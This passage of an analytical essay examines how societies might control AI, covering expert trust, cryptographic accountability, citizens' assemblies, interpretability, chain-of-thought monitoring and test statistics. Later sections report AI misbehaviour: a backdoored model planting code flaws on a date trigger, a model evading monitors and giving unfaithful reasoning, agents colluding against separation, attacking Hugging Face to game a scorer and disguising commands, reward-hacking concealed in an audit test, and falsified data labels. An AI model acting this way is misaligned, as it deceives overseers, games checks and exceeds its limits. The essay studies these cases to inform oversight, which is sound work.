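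Rudin's claim is harder to extend beyond tabular data. Although three rules might replace COMPAS, they could not replace a chatbot. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), neural networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, and decision trees cannot match them on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. London could support the weaker rule, because it would show how much accuracy, if any, people would lose by choosing a model they could understand.

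### When performance can be proven

For performance to replace understanding, people must agree on what counts as success, someone must compare the system fairly with the alternatives, and the system must be used in conditions close to those of the trial. Medicine often meets the first two conditions but can fail the third. Rudin describes a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. Such a model may become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment. A good record on ordinary days also doesn't show that a model will work in an emergency. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used a proprietary model that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars.

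In politics, people often disagree about what counts as success. Zerilli and colleagues cite research on bail decisions which found that satisfying common definitions of fairness means giving up some public safety. A trial can measure how much safety a community would lose under each definition, but the community would still have to decide which one to adopt.

A lender can see whether its borrowers repay, which seems to make performance clearer to measure in markets, but it cannot see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It therefore cannot fairly test its refusals unless it lends to some of those applicants anyway. Even after a large test, a recession can change who is able to repay.

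In culture, a recommendation system may predict very accurately what people will watch, though nobody has agreed that watching more is good for them. It also influences their tastes by choosing what they see, so it may partly cause the behavior it predicts.

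## The view that institutions can hold control for the public

Most citizens could neither run the trials that would prove an AI system's performance nor check the results. People who would rely on institutions don't see this as a problem in itself. They think control requires somebody who understands the system, or at least the evidence about it, and who answers to the public for how they use that knowledge. Air passengers already depend on engine inspectors in this way.

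### Depending on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) defends this kind of dependence as rational. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he had done none of the research himself and doubted that he could ever follow the mathematics. He did have good reason to think that other people had done the research. This is evidence about the experts, not about cancer or physics, but Hardwig argues that it is enough to make the beliefs reasonable. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less reasonable as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of them.

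He goes further and argues that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone they accept as an expert. People who insist on working everything out for themselves end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. Checking up on an expert does not make anyone independent either, since a patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist is relying on more experts.

Hardwig's argument applies only to claims that evidence can support, and every chain of trust has to end with someone who has that evidence. If nobody knows why a model rejects certain borrowers, a regulator who vouches for its reasons is passing on a guess. The regulator could still have good evidence of how often the model is wrong.

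Laypeople also have to work out which experts deserve their trust, and Hardwig admits that they can usually spot only the more obvious quacks. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in a briefing for business leaders, O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, that societies should aim for well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, not simply for more trust. Bernie Madoff's clients, for example, trusted him too much, and he defrauded them of billions of dollars over almost two decades. To place trust well, people have to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill doubts that transparency is enough, because published material is often no use to people who lack the time or knowledge to assess it.

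A citizen can't check an auditor's statistics on the invented lender's model, but may be able to find out who pays the auditor, whether the auditor's earlier reports held up, and whether any of them displeased a client. In the same briefing, for example, James Bardrick, then head of Citi UK, reported that Citi had scored particularly well on honesty in an assessment by the Banking Standards Board. Both he and O'Neill were members of that board. The assessment may have been sound, but a customer would want to know about the connection before relying on it. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor*, O'Neill said that forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

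### Showing different things to different examiners

Even an honest and competent auditor needs access, but organisations sometimes have good reasons not to give it to everyone. People may game a published rule, and a lender's files contain its applicants' finances.

Frank Pasquale proposed qualified transparency for internet companies in 2010. Under this approach, the law can vary how much an organisation reveals, to how many people, and how soon. A lender might have to give a refused applicant the main reasons for the decision, give a court the records of that case, and give a regulator the model and its training data, provided the regulator keeps them confidential. The public might receive a summary of the regulator's findings immediately and the details years later, when competitors could no longer profit from them.

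Showing a lender's model only to a regulator protects legitimate secrets, but the public still has to trust the regulator. The regulator may have too few staff, or its officials may hope to work for the lender later. The lender might also show the regulator one model and use another, a problem cryptography can help with.

### Proving that the same rule applied to everyone

Publishing a rule does not prove that anyone followed it. A taxpayer who has read the tax office's criteria may still wonder whether the office applied them or an official chose this taxpayer on a whim. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how an agency could combine two cryptographic tools to prove that it followed its rule, even if the rule has to stay secret.

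A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The agency runs a file containing its rule through a mathematical procedure that produces a short string of data and an opening key. It publishes the string, typically 128 or 256 bytes long whatever the size of the file, and keeps the key. Nobody can work out the rule from the string. The agency cannot swap the rule later, because finding a different file and key that match the string is practically impossible.

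A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a sales contractor could prove that she had paid enough tax without disclosing what she charged her customers.

The scheme has five steps.

1. Before the agency knows whose cases it will decide, it commits to its rule, R. It publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
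2. In each case, it publishes commitments to the facts, x, and to its decision, y.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that y = R(x), meaning that the committed rule, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed decision.
4. Anyone with the technical skill can check the proof. They learn that the equation holds, but the proof does not reveal R, x or y.
5. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to open the commitments and can confirm that the contents match.

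Every proof refers to the same commitment to R, so outsiders can see that the agency used one rule for everybody. The agency can also prove particular facts about the rule, for example that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different.

Kroll and colleagues apply the scheme to the US lottery that grants 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. Some applicants suspect that the government favours its friends, and winners can face reprisals from people who take the visa as evidence of secret collaboration. The software draws new random numbers each time it runs, so publishing it would not let anyone reproduce the result and check for favouritism, and a public list of applicants would expose the people on it.

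Under the proposal, the State Department would commit to its software well in advance, and also to the application data. The random numbers would come from a starting value that the department could not choose alone. Independent organisations might supply it, for instance, or each applicant might contribute a number. The department could then prove that the announced results followed from the software and the applications. It would have a harder time proving that it had not added fictitious applicants, whose places it could give to anyone.

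The same tools could make secret surveillance more accountable. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a scheme in which judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions and prove that their behaviour is consistent.

In principle, the method works even for a rule that nobody understands. R could be the lender's model with a trillion weights, because the proof concerns the calculation and nobody has to interpret the model. An institution could therefore prevent one kind of abuse, favouritism, without understanding how the model works. However, Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and a model of that size would be a hard case.

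But the proof does not show that the facts in x are true or that R is a good rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme would still have been unlawful if the government had committed to its averaging rule and proved, for every notice it sent to hundreds of thousands of people, that it had applied that same rule.

Somebody therefore has to judge the rule itself. Kroll and colleagues leave questions of legality to the courts, which can appoint technical experts to help. They also urge legislators not to let programmers fill in the details of vague laws, since programmers are unlikely to know much about the policy and cannot be voted out.

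### Which risks to accept

The political scientist Robert Dahl would have objected to letting experts rule even if they were honest, competent and demonstrably consistent. He used the term "guardianship" for government by a specially qualified minority. In 1985 he made the objection about nuclear weapons, which many people would happily leave to specialists. Experts may be able to estimate the risks of each policy, but they have no special authority over which risks to accept, because that choice depends on how much people value what they might gain or lose.

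Suppose a welfare agency is considering a model that would catch 900 more fraudulent claims a year than its staff do, but would also wrongly stop payments to 300 more honest claimants. A statistician can estimate both figures, but can't determine from them whether catching three fraudulent claims justifies leaving one honest person without money. Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts doesn't settle this question, because the statistician has no evidence on it that other citizens lack.

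Some people may reason better than others about values as well as facts, as a defender of guardianship could argue. But the public would still have to identify these people and stop them from abusing their power, which would mean relying on its own judgement in the area where the guardians were supposed to be superior.

In practice, it can be hard to separate the estimate from the value judgement. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) points out in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that a predictive model may mark whole types of family as inherently risky. The model's designers may see this as measurement, while the families may see it as a political decision about how people should live.

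Dahl allowed for delegation. A patient relies on a doctor's knowledge but can refuse an operation or find another doctor. By the same reasoning, institutions hold control on the public's behalf only as long as the public can overrule them and take that control back.

### Refusing a system altogether

The most basic way to overrule experts is to decide that nobody should use a system for a given purpose, however well it works. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that current AI governance largely leaves this option out. Standards bodies, data scientists and interest groups debate how to make systems fair or transparent, but rarely whether a government should use AI in child protection at all.

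At a minimum, Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants citizens to control their government's use of AI. The government would have to disclose that each system exists, even if national security justified keeping some details secret for a time. It would need specific legislation before using a system, and a body independent of the executive could order it to stop using one. The idea for this body comes from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who proposed a separate branch of government to audit and censure officials. Taiwan adopted a version of this branch. Helsinki and Amsterdam already publish registers of their AI systems, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons found that many entries lacked even basic figures on accuracy or fairness.

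A more ambitious version would extend democratic control to private companies. A citizens' assembly, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate, would set the general purposes for which a country allows AI. A later assembly would reconsider them as the technology changed. Other assemblies would make binding rules for particular fields. One on care for the elderly might include older people's representatives, care-home staff and managers, people who care for relatives at home, and perhaps the companies that sell AI to care homes.

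Legislatures can also ban some uses of AI, as the European Union's AI Act does. Bogiatzis-Gibbons objects, however, that the Act leaves many routine government uses with little control and may prevent member states from adopting stricter rules. A ban may also come too late to undo the damage. After Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, its social workers did not get back the skills and responsibilities they had lost to automation.

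An assembly's value depends on what happens to its decisions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels", inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The scale measures how much power an organisation, such as an AI company or a regulator, has handed to a democratic process.

| Level | How the organisation makes the decision |
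|---|---|
| 0 | It decides alone. |
| 1 | It consults a democratic process when it wants to, on a question it chooses, and interprets the answer itself. |
| 2 | A democratic process writes the decision, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance. |
| 3 | The democratic process makes a binding decision, which the organisation must carry out if feasible. |
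| 4 | A specified event, such as the planned release of a model, automatically starts a binding process. |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes. |

In its Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and evaluate principles for an AI system. The company trained a research model on a lightly edited version of these principles and used one clause in training a model it deployed. This was consultation, at level 1. The participants advised on how a model should behave, not on whether Anthropic should release it.

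Ovadya and colleagues would judge the quality of a process before moving it to a higher level and giving it more power. If the participants are unrepresentative, poorly informed or easy to manipulate, a binding process may commit everyone to a bad decision.

### A brake without a driver

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that nobody currently had the means to slow AI development across the industry. Stan (2026) reported the letter on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatures later rose to 1,171. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They see a real risk that automated AI research will advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition makes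 each company and country reluctant to slow down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing frontier AI development.

The signatories have good access to the technology, so their warning deserves weight on the factual question of whether anyone could slow it down. But they don't specify who should decide when to slow it down. If a few companies and governments decided this among themselves, the new tools would strengthen guardianship rather than democratic control.

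In November the argument turned to whether people should eventually give decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that a belief had spread among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Supporters pointed to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer. Mills also cited an interview in which Amodei said people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had said elsewhere that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both publicly defended human control without naming Anthropic.

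Amodei rejected the view attributed to him, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He said the Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI carrying out a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting. Castro writes that Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight, but The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Mills reported in a follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human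 control without changing their products.

Dahl's objection applies to the comparison with self-driving cars, which extends the case for proven performance from single tasks to government. Crash statistics can show that a car drives more safely than a person, but they cannot show which decisions a society should keep for itself. Amodei's reply is consistent with Dahl's objection, since Amodei wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security.

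Lazar's distinction between governing and carrying out a task is harder to apply. A system that handles welfare claims from start to finish carries out a task, but it also enforces an institution's rules, which is part of what he means by governing. Somebody has to decide whether such a system needs democratic approval, and the company selling it has a stake in that decision.

### Whether a public can refuse wisely

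Even if a layperson cannot rationally reject an expert's judgement, a public may still be able to wisely reject a system it does not understand. A patient can have good reasons to refuse an operation without knowing how to perform it. The patient needs to know what the operation is for, how often it succeeds, what could go wrong, what the alternatives are and whether the effects are permanent. Citizens could ask the same questions about a system for detecting welfare fraud.

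Bogiatzis-Gibbons likewise argues that members of an assembly would decide what values a system should serve, examine experts' claims about its effects, and set binding rules. They would not need to choose accuracy measures or training data, and a staff of specialists from several disciplines could help them. Whoever supplies the information can steer the debate, so Bogiatzis-Gibbons also wants competing experts and suggests they could face adversarial questioning.

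The comparison with a patient is limited because a patient's refusal applies only to that patient, while a public decides for everyone. If voters banned the opaque cancer-screening model in the earlier example, doctors would miss more cancers, and most of the voters would not be among the patients affected. A majority could also approve a fraud detector whose mistakes harm welfare claimants. Assemblies for particular fields would give the people affected more say, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons leaves open how to choose the members and count their votes.

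AI can also influence the opinions that people would use to judge it. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Facebook's news feed, through which about four in ten American adults got their news. Its algorithm often directed users with mainstream views to groups run by conspiracy theorists. People who learn about recommendation systems through those same systems can't judge them fully independently. The essay still defends democratic regulation, arguing that democracies have usually coped, if imperfectly, and that the likely alternative is for companies to regulate themselves.

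Lack of understanding is a better reason for a temporary refusal than for a permanent one. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a binding decision could last two years, or until a model passes a particular test. Kroll and colleagues propose expiry dates for government software, so that officials must review it periodically. A society that refuses a system for two years loses any benefits it would have brought in that time, which in medicine may include saved lives. But it keeps the staff and skills to do the work without the system, and Kentucky's experience suggests that these can be hard to recover once lost.

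A wise decision would still depend on what the expert witnesses knew. Adversarial questioning helps when one expert can point out what another has missed or concealed. But if an assembly asked why a frontier model behaved as it did, the developer, the regulator and an independent researcher might all not know.

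## Whether specialists can see inside frontier models

Society can control a system by relying on experts only if some expert understands it. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to provide that understanding by tracing the internal steps that lead to a model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that many researchers assume that understanding models better will make them safer, but that hardly anyone has tested this.

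### Reading what a model represents

As a model processes a text, each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every text. The simplest way to read them is with a probe. To build one, a researcher records the activations for many texts that have some property and many that lack it, then fits a simple formula that separates the two groups.

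Probes can detect behaviour that ordinary safety training fails to remove. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Researchers built a probe from pairs of short exchanges in which the model either confirmed or denied doing something dangerous. They averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction against which to measure new activations. The probe scored above 0.99 at detecting the sabotage, where guessing would score 0.5. But researchers had planted this behaviour, and it left a very clear trace, whereas deception that arose without anyone planting it might not leave such a clear one.

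A probe also finds only what researchers have thought to look for. To find anything else, they would need a list of the concepts the model itself uses. They first tried examining neurons one at a time, and some had a clear role, such as tracking quotation marks. But many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

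Suppose a layer has only two neurons and must represent three concepts. Debt sets the neurons to (1, 0), illness sets them to (0, 1) and travel sets them to (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both debt and travel, so nobody could interpret that neuron on its own. The two neurons together still distinguish all three concepts, as long as only one appears at a time.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to recover such concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training penalizes each feature in proportion to how much of it is used. The autoencoder could rewrite (0.7, 0.7) as 0.7 of debt plus 0.7 of illness, with a penalty of 1.4, or as 1 of travel, with a penalty of 1. The lower penalty favors travel, which is correct. Researchers have used this method to extract millions of features from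 a commercial language model.

The same penalty can produce a wrong answer. A text about medical bills involves both debt and illness, so it sets the neurons to (1, 1). Describing it correctly, as 1 of debt and 1 of illness, incurs a penalty of 2, but 1.43 of travel gives the same activations with a penalty of only 1.43. The autoencoder would reproduce the activations perfectly but identify the text as being about travel. Such errors are harder to spot in real autoencoders, which work with thousands of neurons. Barez and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations accurately without capturing what the model computes.

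### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

A list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. They then have to confirm that the model uses the circuit, since a model can contain information that has no effect on its output.

Researchers confirm that a model uses information by changing its activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a text about debt, saves some of its activations, and pastes them in while the model processes a text about travel. If the output shifts towards debt, the model uses that information. The researcher can also delete a concept and check whether the output changes. In the two-neuron layer, removing the debt direction from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1). If the output doesn't change, the model may still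 normally rely on the deleted information, because another part of the network can take over.

Circuits take a lot of work to find. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, reports that in 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, to explain one simple behaviour, and their explanation still left out a large part of the network. The team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and channels, though in models it had built to be easier to understand. Most methods also explain only how a model chose a single word or part of a word, whereas an agent may write for hours.

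Even a careful explanation of a model may later prove incomplete. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers worked out the algorithm that small networks had learned for a problem in abstract algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. These networks were small and had a precise mathematical task, whereas a chatbot's task in answering a question about debt is not so clearly defined.

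Finally, researchers have to put the findings into words, and they often use language models because no person could label millions of features. One model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes a description, such as "Python code that reads files". Another uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new texts, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. Some newer methods train a model to describe activations directly, or to explain its own activations. Barez and colleagues consider a model's account of itself relatively weak evidence, which is not enough on its own to establish that the model has no hidden objective.

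### Finding an error without being able to fix it

Controlling a system requires correcting its mistakes as well as noticing them. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether information inside a model could help correct its mistakes. They gave two language models 400 medical cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, recognised only 65 of these, yet a probe of its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982.

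The researchers then tried four methods of correcting the errors by changing the models' internal states. They applied the first to Steerling-8B, a model built around named medical concepts, and the other three to Qwen.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting named medical concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting autoencoder features to the levels seen in detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
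| Patching activations | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Adding a direction that separates detected from missed hazards, at the highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting medical concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones. The autoencoder had found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 had no effect. Only the last method clearly helped. It would have raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 80, leaving 64 hazards undetected.

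Basu and colleagues think these results suggest fundamental limits to such methods, but two models far smaller than those at the frontier and an autoencoder trained on just 400 cases are too little evidence for that conclusion. The probe's score may also overstate how well Qwen's internal activations distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell the two kinds of writing apart would score about 0.83. The study does show that researchers can find information inside a model without being able to use it to correct the model, so a regulator should ask for evidence of both abilities.

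### Whether to aim for full understanding

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of understanding neural networks completely. It compares current methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger that shows everything. A safety method that works for known reasons is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give a warning before it fails. The essay concedes that the goal may be impossible and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of success.

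A commenter on the essay argues that no person could hold all the detail a large model has absorbed from the world. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that made the answer wrong. This is a serious objection to any claim that a model has no dangerous tendencies, but it matters less for a claim that a model has a particular flaw, because one well-tested finding can establish that.

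Google DeepMind has taken a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a practical safety task and use whatever internal evidence helps, without waiting for a full explanation. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. DeepMind still works on interpretability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in December it released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far, which it describes as "a microscope".

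The AI Frontiers article goes further and calls the search for mechanisms misguided. It argues that meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and that nobody should expect to compress a model that fills terabytes into a paragraph a person can grasp. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, where accidents are most likely. The article cites a DeepMind study of a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months identifying the components behind one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

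The article recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, an approach its author has helped to develop. This approach still looks inside the model and has similar weaknesses. Barez and colleagues report that the directions researchers extract for steering a model often work less well on related tasks. The compression argument is a strong one against a complete explanation, but an examiner may only need to know whether a lender's model infers applicants' race.

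Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. One success they cite is an experiment in which chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero without anyone explaining the whole system. But such successes make up a small share of the research. In one comparison, instructing or retraining a model often changed its behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods.

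Orgad and colleagues also point out that most methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations. The companies that own the most powerful models rarely give outsiders that access, so the people best able to use these methods usually work for the company whose model they study.

### A model's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone who can read English can look for signs of trouble in it without knowing about neurons. The chain of thought is also useful evidence because a model that needs many steps to solve a problem often has to write some of them down.

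But the text is something the model produces, and it can differ from the computation that leads to the answer. A model can do part of the work in its activations without writing it down, or write a justification that leaves out what really influenced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, includes an example. Testers made a controlled change to health questions, involving a patient's opinion, and it shifted Astra's answers. Astra's written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. (Its final answers, on the other hand, acknowledged the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.)

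Astra can do much more than Sol without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested both models on competition mathematics with no written reasoning, measuring the difficulty of problems in time. Sol solved half the problems at a difficulty of 3.6 minutes, and Astra solved half at 30.9 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

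Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When a tester told it to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), Astra followed the instructions 61% of the time and Sol 16%.

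Astra's written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI found that it became more informative as it got longer, and that most of the decline came from short or empty passages. When told to hide what it was doing, Astra sometimes got past the company's monitors, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal its reasoning on tasks that required a lot of reasoning.

### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and that auditors would need methods beyond reading its chain of thought. The company also reported that Astra behaved better, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both claims may be true, but fewer flags are less reassuring when auditors also have less reasoning to read.

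The cause of the change is in dispute. Shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI disputed this, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The company said Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional and the model's thinking had not moved into a hidden layer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

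Pachocki also co-authored a 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI reported the decline, but outsiders can't check its account of the cause without knowing how it built and trained the model.

In November OpenAI published research on the wider trend, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It found that better initial training and some design changes help models reason without writing. Further training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The study's measures are indirect and don't settle what happened with Astra, but they suggest that monitoring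 can become harder even if no developer tries to hide anything.

OpenAI has said it won't let monitoring decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are safe. Control requires this kind of limit, but the company sets it and decides whether a model has crossed it.

### When AI has to investigate AI

The investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face shows that written reasoning can reveal a lot but can be hard to use. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research. They established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents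 took part in the attack.

The agents' reasoning helped explain why they attacked Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked mainly to learn how it worked. Someone who saw only the attack might have assumed they wanted to steal the answers.

The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their work, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale.

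The investigators relied so heavily on AI agents because they had around 1,300 of these records, each extremely long. They used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's services, so models from the company under investigation probably did much of the reading. The researchers warned that this dependence could weaken the investigation, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*.

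Wijk and colleagues also depended on OpenAI for records, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for its openness. But they acknowledged that, while drafting the report, they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had influenced some of their judgement calls. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that.

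### Who checks the explanation

When one AI system explains another, somebody has to check the explanation. Barez and colleagues warn that an automated investigator can repeat the same mistake across everything it examines. It may also report mainly positive results, or skew its findings toward what its users seem to want. People may trust its work because it looks thorough.

One proposal is for human experts to review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%. Suppose an AI system has labelled a million features. At five minutes each, checking 5% of the labels would take one person about two years of full-time work. This would give a good estimate of how often the system is wrong, but it could easily miss rare errors. If ten wrong labels concealed something dangerous, the sample would have a 60% chance of missing all ten.

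Barez and colleagues therefore suggest additional checks. Auditors can ask several different models for explanations and investigate any disagreements, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Auditors can also confirm some explanations by intervening in the model, and test the automated investigator on features people already understand or ones designed to mislead it. These checks don't require a person to follow every step, but someone independent of the developer has to design them and keep the answers secret.

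### What would settle the question

One way to test whether specialists can see inside a model is to hide a problem in it and have them look for it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes such a test. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scorers used in training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was. Three found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. The successful teams could search the training data as well as study the model's internals, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

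A more decisive test would use a frontier model and give every team the same time and the same training data, but let only some of them examine the model's activations. An independent body would plant problems in some models and leave others without any, to count false alarms. The teams would also have to predict how each model would behave in situations the teams had not seen, since an explanation that yields no new predictions may be plausible but wrong. The body would then repeat the test on later models, which may be harder to interpret.

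If the teams with access to activations consistently found more problems and raised no more false alarms, a regulator would have good reason to demand that access. The regulator still could not certify that a model had no hidden objectives, because planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise in training. If access made no difference, the regulator would do better to spend its money on studying how models behave.

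## Whether tests can show that a system is safe to use

People study a model's behavior mostly by testing it. A record of thousands of tests without a failure proves less than it seems to, even though London's argument that proven performance can replace understanding looks strongest in that case.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails at random in a fraction p of its uses. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a flawed system can have a clean record by luck. Statisticians usually take the largest plausible p to be the value at which the chance of a clean record is 5%.

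After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of n trials without a failure, equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that would mean 30,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100 million, or about one failure a day, testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure. The true rate may be far below the upper limit set by the tests, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

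Tests set a looser limit on the failure rate for small groups. If the invented lender tests its model on 10,000 applications and finds no failures, but only 100 of the applications come from people over 75, the failure rate for that group could still be 3%.

OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulation. The company's monitor never gave its most serious rating, which is for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, such actions could still occur as often as about once in every 18,000 tasks, or more often if the monitor failed to recognise any.

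### Tests that differ from real use

The rule of three holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet. A change in the instructions can break this assumption. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times that limit.

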